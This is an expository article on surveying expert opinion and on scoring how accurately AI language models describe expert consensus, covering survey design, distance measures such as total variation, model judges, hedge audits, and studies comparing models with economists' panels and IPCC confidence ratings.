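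Karger and colleagues asked for much more of their respondents' time, about eight hours on average, and paid experts $100 an hour. They contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished and 121 met the criteria for the final sample. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less widely published than those on the invitation list. Karger and colleagues therefore gave more weight to answers from people whose level of experience or part of the world was under-represented. This made a small to moderate difference to the growth forecasts and a larger one to some forecasts of how many people would be in the labour force.

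A survey's label for its respondents can also make them sound more eminent than they are. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, refers to "69 leading economists". According to the full paper, only two of the 69 come from the category of well-known economists, and 63% had never published in one of the discipline's top five journals. Publishing in those journals is a demanding standard, and many of the 69 were experienced researchers, but a model that read only the summary could easily describe them as the profession's elite.

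With small panels, a few people can change the result. The Clark Center data contain about 52 responses per proposition, so one economist accounts for about two percentage points. A modal answer from a small sample can also hide disagreement. *Expert opinion in decision-making*, a review of ways to consult experts, ranked six methods by rigour and asked 80 researchers for their own rankings. Only 11 completed the survey. Their modal rank matched the review's own for five of the six methods, but a standard measure of agreement, on which 0 means none and 1 means complete agreement, was only 0.04. The review rightly does not treat the result as an endorsement.

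Answers also go out of date, sometimes quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions of the AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Researchers answered the latest edition in December 2024, about 21 months before the results came out. The 2026 panel on eight-hour software tasks had this problem even while it was running. METR, the organisation whose measurements the question relied on, added a newer AI model to its results towards the end of the survey period, after some forecasters may already have answered.

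Surveying the same people again helps to show whether experts have changed their minds or the sample has changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave 2060 as the date for human-level machine intelligence, close to the answer from 2016. Those who had also answered in 2016 moved their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076, but this group was so small that the shift could have been due to chance.

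### Polling scientists in ten seconds

Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, leads an attempt to make surveys of scientists faster and more representative. In June 2023 his network emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to ask how far they agreed with one statement, that science has established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Nearly every email came from someone at the scientist's own institution. Scientists clicked on a link and chose one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which took about ten seconds. Each link worked only once, and the survey recorded the scientist's field and institution but not their name.

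The response rate was 33.9%, compared with 7% to 25% in four earlier surveys of scientists that Vickers and colleagues cite. A later survey of astrobiologists used the same method and had a response rate of 44.6%. The network has since grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 scientists, which should allow comparisons between fields and regions.

Overall, 93.2% agreed or strongly agreed that a virus causes COVID-19. This is lower than one might expect for such a well-established fact, and lower than some figures for human-caused climate change. Agreement also fell during the survey, from 95.2% in the first 4,505 responses to about 89% in the 2,302 later ones. If scientists who are reluctant to respond are more likely to disagree, including the two thirds who never replied might lower the figure further, although nobody can tell from the responses alone.

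Some of the disagreement was probably about the wording. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed. Vickers and colleagues suspected that the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" worked badly there, partly because many Argentine scientists study philosophy of science and the invitation came from a philosopher. They sent 577 CONICET scientists a new version in Spanish, which said that scientific evidence shows a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 143 who replied, 142 agreed. The later survey may have attracted different people, but that seems unlikely to account for a rise of more than 20 percentage points.

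Vickers and colleagues also describe choices researchers make after collecting the answers. Researchers can count neutral answers or leave them out, and can give "strongly agree" the same weight as "agree" or double it, so the same data can produce four possible scores. Vickers and colleagues propose using the COVID-19 result as a baseline rather than treating any score as the true level of consensus. If scientists agree almost unanimously that a virus causes COVID-19 and the method gives 93%, then 93% on a similarly worded climate statement would also indicate a solid consensus. This makes sense for surveys that use the same method, but it doesn't help compare them with the Clark Center's panels or a count of abstracts.

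### What a survey cannot settle

Even a perfect survey would show only what experts believe. From the 1930s to the 1950s, many geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia dismissed continental drift, the idea that the continents move, while South African geologists were more open to it. A good survey of American geologists in 1940 might have found strong agreement on a conclusion that turned out to be wrong. A survey that included South Africa could have shown that geologists there were less sure.

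Answers to policy questions also reflect values, as they would if the bus survey had asked whether a city should pay for free buses. In the institute's survey, 37.4% of economists supported a universal basic income, compared with 47.9% of the public. Those figures alone don't show how much of the gap comes from different beliefs about the policy's effects.

The most common limitation is that nobody has surveyed experts on the question. The Clark Center's panels considered 885 economic propositions in about 14 years, while users can ask a chatbot about expert opinion on any subject. A survey on a related question may help, but as the two descriptions of advanced AI show, a small change in the question can produce a very different answer. If no one has surveyed transport economists about free buses, any percentage a chatbot gives is its own estimate.

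## How is a model's answer scored against a survey?

To score a model's account of expert opinion, a tester picks a survey question with a known date, wording and group of respondents, and asks the model about it in several ways. The tester collects many replies, works out the split of expert opinion that each one implies, and measures how far that split is from the survey's. The score also needs a margin of error, because a survey usually covers only some of the experts, and because readers can interpret the same reply differently.

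The survey's date matters because models learn from text written over many years. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 with a survey from 2019. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether a model reproduces the opinions of one period or a blend of several. If a tester asks what economists thought in 2025 about free buses, a mismatch with a 2025 survey is easier to call an error. Most users don't give a date, though, and a tester who also leaves it out should compare the answer with the most recent survey available.

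The same prompt can produce different replies, so a single reply is weak evidence. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes a comparison with a survey of 20 security practitioners, in which each model ran ten times on identical prompts. Repeating a prompt shows how much the replies vary by chance, but not how much they depend on the wording. To test the effect of wording, a tester could write five versions of the bus question and collect ten replies to each. Replies to the same version will probably resemble each other, so the 50 replies are not independent. The tester should therefore report the spread between versions as well as the overall average.

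### Four kinds of answer

A tester can ask a model for at least four kinds of answer, and each measures something different.

| Kind of answer | Example prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vote | "Free buses reduce car traffic. Agree, uncertain or disagree?" | The model's position on the claim |
| An estimate of expert shares | "What percentage of economists agree, are uncertain and disagree?" | The figures the model gives when asked for them |
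| Simulated respondents | "You are a transport economist. Do you agree?", asked many times | The distribution that emerges from many separate answers |
| Ordinary prose | "What do economists think about free buses and traffic?" | The account that a user would read |

Users mostly read ordinary prose, but researchers often test votes and percentages instead because they are much easier to score. A model that does well on one of these may not do well on the others.

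Comparing a model's own votes with a survey shows very little about how it describes expert opinion, since its own position is separate from its account of what experts think. Votes also depend on the answer options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a test in which 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which of two things they preferred. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of the answers were neutral. A test without those options would have recorded many of them as firm preferences.

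A model's estimate of a distribution can also differ from the distribution it produces when simulating answers. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model how biased a coin was and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to the words for heads and tails were far from the stated bias, although it was much more accurate when it wrote the probabilities as text. The researchers then tested several models on the views of groups such as Democrats and Republicans. GPT-4's estimates of each group's answers were 22.9 percentage points off on average, by a measure explained below. The probabilities it assigned to the answer options were 55.0 points off, worse than the 36.3 points for giving every option the same share.

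Newer models show a similar gap. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three open models about the opinions of people in different countries, using questions from the World Values Survey. For 37% of the questions, the answer the model estimated to be most common was not the one it would choose when answering as a typical member of the group. A model's estimate can therefore score well even if the model would rarely or never give the answer it estimates to be most common.

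Training a model to be an assistant can improve its estimates of survey results while making its simulations of individual respondents less accurate. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three pairs of models, each with a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further as an assistant. In a 32-billion-parameter pair from the Olmo family, the assistant's estimates had an error of 18.5 points, compared with 22.3 for the base model. When the models played individual respondents, the assistant's error was 42.7 points, compared with 27.4 for the base model. They also found that the assistants' simulated replies were far more alike than the base models', so the simulated groups showed too little variety.

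The results aren't always so far apart. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares estimates with simulations on nine behavioural science tasks and finds that models which do well at one mostly do well at the other. The main exceptions are models built to predict human behaviour. One, Centaur-70B, came second at simulation and last at estimation.

All these comparisons are between answers given as numbers or choices, and nearly all concern the general public, so they don't show how a model would describe economists in a paragraph. Research on models' own opinions gives some reason to expect prose answers to differ. *GYROval* (2026) reviews studies that compared forced choices with freer answers and finds that their results conflict even on the direction of the effect. A model could estimate that 58% of economists agree and, in its next conversation, write that economists are divided. Testers have to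 score the prose to find out what users read.

### Scoring the bus survey

In the bus survey, 58% of economists agreed, 24% were uncertain and 18% disagreed. Suppose one reply says that nearly all economists agree, and another says that experts are split. The tester reads the first as 90% agreeing, 5% uncertain and 5% disagreeing, and the second as 45% agreeing, 10% uncertain and 45% disagreeing.

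A common measure of the gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For the reply "nearly all agree", it is:

½ × (|90 − 58| + |5 − 24| + |5 − 18|) = ½ × (32 + 19 + 13) = 32 points

Halving the sum avoids counting people twice, since anyone who leaves one group has to join another. A distance of 32 points means that 32 of every 100 economists would have to change groups to make the reply correct. For "experts are split", the distance is ½ × (13 + 14 + 27) = 27 points.

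These distances show that both replies are well off the mark, but not that one exaggerates the agreement and the other understates it. To see the direction, the tester can leave out the uncertain group and calculate the leading side's share of those who take a side:

leading side's share = agree ÷ (agree + disagree)

The leading side's share is 58 ÷ 76, or about 76%, in the survey, 95% in the first reply and 50% in the second. Subtracting the survey's share from each reply's share gives a signed error. The error is about +19 points for "nearly all agree", which indicates false consensus, and about −26 points for "experts are split", which indicates false balance. The leading side is always the one that leads in the survey, so a reply that reversed the majority would have an even larger negative error.

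The signed error also has a limitation, because it does not count anyone who is uncertain. The table adds a reply that leaves these people out and a guess that gives each group the same share.

| Reply | Agree / uncertain / disagree | Total variation distance | Leading side's share | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nearly all agree" | 90 / 5 / 5 | 32 | 95% | +18 |
| "Experts are split" | 45 / 10 / 45 | 27 | 50% | −26 |
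| "Three quarters agree and a quarter disagree" | 75 / 0 / 25 | 24 | 75% | −1 |
| Equal shares | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 25 | 50% | −26 |

The answer "three quarters agree and a quarter disagree" scores almost perfectly on signed error, even though it raises agreement from 58% to 75% and leaves out the nearly one quarter of economists who were uncertain. The distance of 24 points reveals the problem. A tester needs both measures and should also report how the answer treated the uncertain group.

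The row of equal shares contains no information about economists, yet it comes closer to the survey than either "nearly all agree" or "experts are split", so a distance needs a baseline to compare it with. Such results have misled people who use these scores to find which group a model resembles most. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, 2023) gave 43 models questions from a United States census survey and found that the models preferred whichever answer was labelled A. When they randomised the order of the options, the models' answers moved towards equal shares, and the models then seemed to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely one model's estimates matched their opinions, Mongolia came second, apparently because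 Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options.

Researchers also use the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account. Total variation treats an economist who moves from "agree" to "uncertain" the same as one who moves from "agree" to "disagree". The Wasserstein distance counts the first move as one step and the second as two. On this measure, "nearly all agree" is 0.45 steps per economist from the survey, and "experts are split" is 0.40. The Wasserstein distance is useful for scales that run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", but "no opinion" has no natural place on such a scale.

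Averaging replies can also hide errors. Suppose half of a model's replies say that nearly all economists agree and the other half say that experts are split. The average implied distribution is 67.5% agreeing, 7.5% uncertain and 25% disagreeing. Among those who take a side, 73% agree, which is only about 3 points below the survey even though every reply was badly wrong. The tester should therefore score each reply separately. Averaging those scores would let positive and negative errors cancel out, so the tester should also report how often the replies err in each direction.

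### How large an error has to be

If the survey had reached a random sample of 100 economists, 76 of them would have taken a side. The 95% margin of error for the leading side's share is then:

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.10, or about 10 points

The true share among all economists who take a side could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 86%. The replies "nearly all agree" (95%) and "experts are split" (50%) are both outside this range, so they still count as false consensus and false balance. A reply that implied 84% would be inside the range, so the survey can't show whether it is wrong.

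With 500 economists, as in the original example, 380 take a side and the margin shrinks to about 4 points, so the reply that implied 84% would now count as an exaggeration. With only 20 respondents, as in the security survey, about 15 might take a side and the margin would exceed 20 points, so even "nearly all agree" would be hard to count as an exaggeration. Non-response adds uncertainty that these margins leave out.

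Sampling error affects the total variation distance differently, because absolute differences never cancel out. A reply that described the whole profession perfectly would still be about 5 points away, on average, from a random sample of 100 economists. Meister and colleagues calculated that samples of 30 answers drawn from the true distributions were, on average, 11.5 points away from them. A small distance from a small survey is therefore no evidence of an error.

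The verdict also depends on how the tester reads the reply. If another reader took "nearly all agree" to mean 80% agreeing, 10% uncertain and 10% disagreeing, the signed error would fall from 18 points to 13, still outside the 10-point margin. If they took it to mean 75%, 10% and 15%, the error would be 7 points, within the margin, and the verdict would no longer hold. Collecting more replies from the model wouldn't settle how to read them, or make up for the small size of the survey.

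### Turning prose into numbers

Two human coders who haven't seen the survey results can read each reply separately and write down the three shares. They follow a rule book that converts phrases to numbers, for example "nearly all agree" to 90%, 5% and 5%. The tester then reports how often the coders differed. The rule book makes the results repeatable, but its figures are guesses by whoever wrote it and may be wrong.

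A tester can instead ask ordinary readers of the model's answer how many of 100 economists they think agree, are uncertain and disagree. This comes closest to measuring the distribution the answer implies. It also shows when a phrase is too vague to score. Readers gave such a wide range for "experts believe" that almost no survey result could contradict it, so a tester should record such a reply as vague rather than pick a midpoint and mark it wrong.

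Reading thousands of replies is expensive, so researchers often give the work to another language model, known as a model judge. Grief-Albert and colleagues used one to sort simulated interview answers into survey options. Its agreement with one expert annotator was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to be useful, but the judge and the annotator still sorted some answers differently. Another automatic method, Semantic Similarity Rating, compares the meaning of an answer with a set of reference statements.

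Most of these methods were designed for a single person's opinion, which is easier to code than a description of many people's opinions. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes a method in which a model answers freely, and a second prompt is then used to check whether the answer expresses a preference for exactly one of the survey's options. An accurate account of the bus survey would fail this check because it describes three groups. In the tests for *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the category "refused" contained both real refusals and answers that matched no option. If a tester did this with accounts of expert opinion, careful descriptions of disagreement could be counted as refusals.

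Model judges may also interpret some phrases differently from people. Peters and colleagues tested two models, and both interpreted general scientific claims more broadly than laypeople did. A judge with the same tendency might take "economists say" to mean something closer to unanimity than a human reader would.

### Model judges on questions without a consensus

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle disagreement when they act as judges. Its No-Consensus Benchmark contains about 900 questions that each have two defensible answers, drawn from ten datasets. Some are matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Others are moral dilemmas, political controversies or unsolved scientific problems, such as whether there are parallel universes. For the datasets with enough human answers, Radharapu and colleagues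 mostly kept questions on which no more than 70% of people had chosen the same answer.

The researchers gave the questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which newer systems have since replaced. Each model had to answer the questions itself and could call them debatable. It also had to judge short arguments for the two sides, either by comparing them directly or by scoring each from 0 to 10. A tie between the sides counted as neutral. In a further test, two copies of the model debated the question and a third chose a winner or declared a tie.

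The models were generally most neutral when they answered the questions themselves. All five became less neutral when they compared two arguments directly. The results were more mixed when they scored each argument separately, partly because judges often gave two well-written arguments the same score, whatever position each took. Debates usually reduced neutrality too, and changing which models debated had little effect on how often a judge declared a tie. Where Radharapu and colleagues had the full distribution of human answers, the more decisive judges matched it less well.

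A model used to detect false balance could have the same problem. It might treat an accurate report of disagreement as a weak answer, or its bias for or against free buses might affect how it interprets a reply's claims about economists. But Radharapu and colleagues asked which of two arguments was better, not what share of experts a paragraph implied held a view, and a judge could be poor at the first task and adequate at the second. Comparing its estimates with those of human readers on a sample of replies would test this.

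In an early trial, GPT-4o seldom took a neutral position unless the prompt offered one, so Radharapu and colleagues added a neutral option throughout. A judge of expert opinion would similarly need the option to answer "mixed" or "unclear".

Using several judges may help. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) describes a project that measures political positions with nine models from eight laboratories, treating each as a judge that can be wrong. Disagreement among the models shows which ratings are doubtful, but agreement does less to show that a rating is correct, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. The project plans to compare the models' ratings with those of human raters but has not yet done so.

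### Counting hedges

Searching replies for hedging words avoids the need for a judge. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit that looks for subjects on which a model presents disputed claims as settled. Gemini 3.5 Flash proposes a type of topic and writes 20 questions about it, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation or what caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations. A program then checks whether GPT-4o-mini's replies contain any words from a list of hedges. Madras and colleagues assume that a well-calibrated model would hedge in at least 67% of replies on disputed topics, so the audit tests whether more than 33% of the replies contain no hedge.

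Testing many topics creates a risk of false alarms. If a tester checked a perfectly accurate model against all 885 propositions in the economists' panels, using the usual 5% significance threshold, about 44 would look like errors by chance. Madras and colleagues therefore limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real, to 10%. Their method tracks the evidence for each pattern like the money of someone betting against the 33% rate. The total grows when a round of replies supports the pattern and shrinks when a round doesn't, and the method reports the pattern only if the total gets large enough.

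In the hedging audit, this method produced an average of about 12 patterns per run, of which 11.7 held up when tested on 100 new questions. Asking GPT-4o-mini to describe its own behaviour was much less reliable. When Madras and colleagues tried this, they got 7.5 patterns per run, and fewer than one held up.

They report results for disputed topics, but their set of tasks is meant to cover settled ones too. On a settled topic, the test would instead look for too much hedging. Comparing the two is important because a model that hedged everywhere would pass on disputed topics and fail on settled ones.

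A hedge count can't measure expert agreement by itself. "Of the economists surveyed, 58% agreed and 18% disagreed" is accurate without a hedge, while "all economists accept that free buses may reduce traffic" describes economists as unanimous even though it contains the hedge "may". The auditors also assumed the 67% standard rather than taking it from a survey of experts. Hedge counts are probably most useful for finding subjects to examine more closely.

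### Checks that need no survey

If no survey exists, a tester can still check whether a model's replies are consistent. "Abolishing bus fares" and "making buses free" describe the same policy, so if the model replies "nearly all economists agree" to one wording and "economists are split" to the other, at least one reply must be wrong.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses this kind of test for political bias, changing either the terms in a question or its premise. It uses both multiple-choice questions and open text, partly because models may tend to agree with whatever statement a multiple-choice question contains. But *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) found that even in open text, minor changes to the prompt had a large influence on whether models agreed with political statements. These studies looked at models' own positions, but a tester could use the same method for accounts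 of expert opinion, and could also vary the attitudes that users express.

Another check compares a model's prose with its own figures. The tester asks what economists think about free buses, scores the reply, and then asks for the percentages in a new conversation. If the prose implies an even split but the model estimates 58% on one side and 18% on the other, the first reply was worse than the model could have given. The tester can also reverse the claim in the question to check for consistency. If one reply states that most economists think free buses reduce traffic, a reply in another conversation shouldn't state that most doubt it.

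Passing these checks doesn't make an account accurate, because a model that always wrote "economists agree" would pass most of them. A model can also fail a check without being wrong. AI researchers gave very different dates for two similar descriptions of advanced AI, so a model that reported the same date for both would be consistent but wrong. The tester has to be confident that experts would answer two wordings the same way before treating them as equivalent.

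## How closely do models match economists and climate scientists?

Researchers have compared models with experts most thoroughly in economics and climate science. Models in the economics test voted on propositions that panels of economists had already voted on, while those in the climate tests stated how confident scientists were in a finding. The climate tests are closer to what a user wants to know about expert opinion, but the economics test covers more models, including newer ones.

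### Models voting as economists

Coupé (2024), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeatedly asked ChatGPT questions from surveys of economists. GPT-3.5 gave strong opinions, while the newer GPT-4o answered much more like an average economist, though it was still more likely than economists to accept unconventional views about the economics profession.

In March 2026, Gürdal and Torul published a much larger comparison with the Clark Center's panels, drawing on 45,983 responses to the 885 propositions. They tested 15 models, three each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, ranging from older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told every model to vote as an expert academic economist and to give one or two sentences of reasoning and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Their prompt labelled each proposition an "IGM poll question", using the panel's former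 name.

Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. The researchers set it to 0, so each model gave a single, repeatable vote on each proposition. They used only one wording of the prompt, so the results don't show how much the votes depend on the wording.

Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the economists' most common answer most often, on 64.6% of propositions, and Grok 4.1 least often, on 45.2%. The table compares the economists' and models' answers across all propositions. The middle column leaves out economists who gave no opinion, and it is the fairer comparison because the models could not abstain.

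| Answer | All economists' responses | Economists who gave an opinion | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | – | – |

Gürdal and Torul note that the models chose "agree" nearly twice as often as the economists did, and about one and a half times as often as economists who gave an opinion. The difference almost disappears when the two kinds of agreement are combined: the models supported 60% of the propositions, and 57% of the economists' answers were supportive. The models were half as likely to be uncertain and more likely to disagree. Much of the extra disagreement came from particular models. Grok 4.1 chose "disagree" on 43.7% of propositions and DeepSeek Reasoner on 34.9%, compared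 with about 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

The near absence of "strongly agree" is the most striking result in the table, but some of it is to be expected when a model's single vote is compared with the votes of about 50 economists. Suppose that on each of 100 propositions, 30% of economists strongly agreed, 50% agreed and 20% were uncertain. A model that always gave the most common answer would get a perfect score by voting "agree" 100 times and never "strongly agree".

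This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Unless economists were never that united, "strongly agree" must have been their most common answer on some of the 885 propositions, and a model that never gives that answer will miss all of them. Of the five models that Gürdal and Torul treat as their companies' flagships, only Gemini 3.1 Pro ever strongly agreed, on 1.4% of propositions. A better test would count how often "strongly agree" was the economists' most common answer and compare the models with that figure.

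### How good is a 58% match?

On average, the 15 models chose the economist panel's most common answer on about 58% of propositions. Individual panel members chose it 52.4% of the time, even though their own votes help decide which answer is most common. Only Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek Reasoner chose it less often than the panel members did.

A program that always voted "agree" would also be a useful baseline. It would match every proposition on which "agree" was the modal answer, and "agree" was easily the economists' most common response. It would do even better on near matches, which count any answer within one step of the modal one, because "agree" is one step from both "strongly agree" and "uncertain". This makes the models' near-match rates, from 78.0% to 96.6%, less impressive.

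The correlation between a model's votes and the economists' average answers is better evidence, since a program that always gave the same vote would show no correlation. It ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.78 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models can clearly distinguish many of the propositions that economists favour from those they reject.

Every model did worse on propositions about what "should" happen than on factual ones, by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points. Gürdal and Torul sorted the propositions by keyword and found only 134 "should" propositions. Economists may also be more divided on these, which would lower the match rate for any model.

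These results all concern models' own votes, which may often match their descriptions of the profession but are not the same thing. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes a test in which models answered whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would. The two answers differed in only about 10% of cases. The statements were about common sense, where there is little reason for a model's answer to differ from the majority's, so the gap could be wider in economics.

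A model could also have been recalling the panel's answers instead of voting, because the prompt named the poll and the Clark Center publishes the results. To check for this, Gürdal and Torul compared errors on propositions from just before and just after a model's training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by a statistically significant 0.21 steps on the answer scale, while Claude 3 Haiku's hardly changed. These results cover two older models, so they don't establish how much the others relied on memory.

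### Models agree with one another more than economists do

On average, two models gave the same answer to 69.4% of the propositions, compared with 39.1% for two economists. A difference is to be expected here too, because models that all lean towards the majority view will tend to agree with one another. But the models agreed with one another more often than they agreed with the majority. On average, two models can both match the economists' most common answer on at most about 58% of propositions, so they must have shared a different answer on at least another 11% or so.

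If someone consults three chatbots to see whether experts agree, matching replies could reflect a tendency the models share rather than a view most economists hold. Using models from different companies would help very little, since models from the same company agreed 70.8% of the time and models from different companies agreed 69.2% of the time.

Gürdal and Torul also found that four of the five flagship models were about two percentage points more likely to agree with a Nobel laureate than with an otherwise similar panellist on the same proposition. They suggest that training data give extra weight to famous economists. Alternatively, laureates on the panel may vote with the majority slightly more often, in which case any model that follows the majority would appear to favour them.

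### When economists are divided

The models' match rate was lower on propositions from after 2019, but Gürdal and Torul found that this had less to do with the date than with how much the economists disagreed. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the economists' votes, which is 0.5 steps for an even split between "strongly agree" and "agree" and 1 step for an even split between "agree" and "disagree". In their analysis, an increase from 0.5 to 1 went with an increase of about 0.2 steps in the models' average error. Errors also rose with the share of economists who were uncertain. Once they accounted for both, the effect of the date was no longer statistically significant.

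They conclude that models fail on contested questions because there is no clear consensus in the training data. That may be right, but the most common answer is also harder to match when opinion is divided. In Koehler's minimum-wage example, 38% of economists agreed and 36% disagreed. A model that gave either answer would have agreed with more than a third of the panel and could still have been marked wrong.

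Economists also match one another less often on contested questions. Two economists gave the same answer 46.5% of the time on the least contested third of propositions and 31.2% of the time on the most contested third. For two models, the figures were 79.6% and 61.0%. To show that models are especially weak on contested questions, an analysis would have to compare the fall in their match rate with the fall in an individual economist's, but the analysis of errors covers only the models. Disagreement, uncertainty and the date together explained less than a tenth of the variation in the models' errors.

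### Does confidence fall when economists disagree?

The models' average confidence was 7.47 out of 10, and the economists' was 5.78. Gürdal and Torul treat a confidence of 7 out of 10 as a 70% chance of matching the modal answer, which is one reason they call the models overconfident. By that standard, 13 of the 15 models were better calibrated than the economists. But nobody asked the economists to predict their colleagues' votes. An economist or a model that is sure of a minority view may be right about the economy, so a mismatch with the panel doesn't show that either was too confident.

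The table shows results for the five flagship models. For the economists, it leaves out those who gave no opinion.

| | Match with modal answer | Mean confidence | Voted "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 6.7 | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 8.0 | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 6.5 | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 7.3 | 8.1% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 8.4 | 0.7% |
| Individual economists | 52.4% | 5.8 | 25.6% |

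A sounder test is whether a model's confidence falls as the economists disagree more. This test compares each model with itself and doesn't treat the modal answer as correct. Confidence fell for all five flagship models, but by very different amounts. Gürdal and Torul estimate how much it would fall if the economists went from an even split between "strongly agree" and "agree" to an even split between "agree" and "disagree". Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence would fall the most, by about 1.25 points out of 10, and Grok 4.1's the least, by about 0.35.

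Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3 Chat voted "uncertain" more often when the economists were more divided, while Grok 4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku almost never did, however divided the economists were. Claude 3 Haiku's confidence scores also carried very little information. They were about as varied as if it had used only two scores equally often, while the economists' scores were as varied as if they had used nine.

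On the most contested third of the propositions, a one-point rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence went with a rise of about 7 percentage points in its match rate. The rise was about 17 points for Grok 4 and close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4 was therefore among the most informative models on this measure, but its successor, Grok 4.1, barely responded to disagreement, so a result for one model may not hold for the next version.

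The drops in confidence suggest that some models detect how contested a question is, but they don't show that the models' answers would mention the disagreement. A model could lower its confidence in a vote on free buses from 8 to 7 and still write that economists agree.

### Inferring a vote from the reasoning

Gürdal and Torul suspected that the models' opinions were stronger than their mild votes suggested, so they also analysed the short explanations accompanying the votes. They adapted Semantic Similarity Rating, a method other researchers had used to estimate how likely consumers were to buy a product.

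For each proposition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote five reference statements, one justifying each answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An OpenAI system then turned these statements and the models' explanations into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The researchers measured how similar each explanation was to each of the five statements and converted the similarities into shares:

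share for one answer = exp(its similarity ÷ 0.01) ÷ the sum of exp(similarity ÷ 0.01) over all five answers

Suppose a model's explanation of its vote on free buses has a similarity of 0.80 to the statement for "agree", 0.79 to "strongly agree", 0.77 to "uncertain", 0.76 to "disagree" and 0.75 to "strongly disagree". The formula gives "agree" 69%, "strongly agree" 25% and the other three about 5% combined. Because the formula divides by 0.01, a gap of only 0.01 in similarity makes one share about 2.7 times the other.

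On this measure, "strongly agree" averaged a 22.3% share in the models' explanations, although the models voted for it only 0.1% of the time. "Strongly disagree" averaged 13.9%, more than four times the economists' rate. Gürdal and Torul interpret this as a sign that the models have convictions that training keeps out of their votes.

The researchers acknowledge a circularity in their method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reference statements and was also one of the models tested, so its explanations may resemble the statements simply because it wrote both. It had the smallest average gap between its votes and the answers inferred from its explanations, at 0.63 steps, although Gemini 3.0 Flash was close at 0.68. This problem doesn't affect the match rates, which use only the votes.

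The method may not measure conviction at all. If it revealed the models' real opinions better than their votes did, one might expect those opinions to be at least as close to the economists' as the votes were. Instead, exact matches fell to between 28.5% and 38.3%, and every model's correlation with the economists' average answers fell too. Gürdal and Torul take this as a sign that models often reach the economists' answer by different reasoning, but it could also be noise. Explanations of why free buses do or don't cut traffic will share most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings may be close together, and the formula magnifies small differences.

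The results on ideology add to the doubt. Most models' votes were slightly more likely to match those of economists at the University of Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favour free markets. But on propositions where simulated versions of the economists Daron Acemoglu and John Cochrane disagreed strongly, 14 of the 15 models gave explanations closer to those of Acemoglu, who is less market-oriented. Gürdal and Torul suggest that the models may combine one school's conclusions with another's reasoning, but a simpler possibility would be that the method of comparing explanations is unreliable. One way to check would be to apply the method to the comments that panel members write beside their votes and see whether it correctly infers their votes.

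### Restoring the IPCC's confidence labels

For *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 statements from the IPCC's latest reports, removed the confidence level the IPCC had assigned to each, and asked models to restore it. The prompt explained that climate scientists had rated each statement and asked, "What is their confidence level?" The correct answer was therefore the scientists' rating, even if the model would have rated the statement differently.

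In June 2023 Lacombe and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Cohere's Command-XL on 300 of the statements. The possible answers were low, medium, high and very high confidence. GPT-4 did best, choosing the correct label for 44.3% of the statements without examples and 47.0% after seeing four. Three college-educated volunteers with no scientific training scored 36.2%. The researchers compare these scores with the 25% expected from random guessing, but the test set contained twice as many "medium" and "high" labels as "low" and "very high" ones. Always answering "high" would have scored 33.3%, more than Command-XL did.

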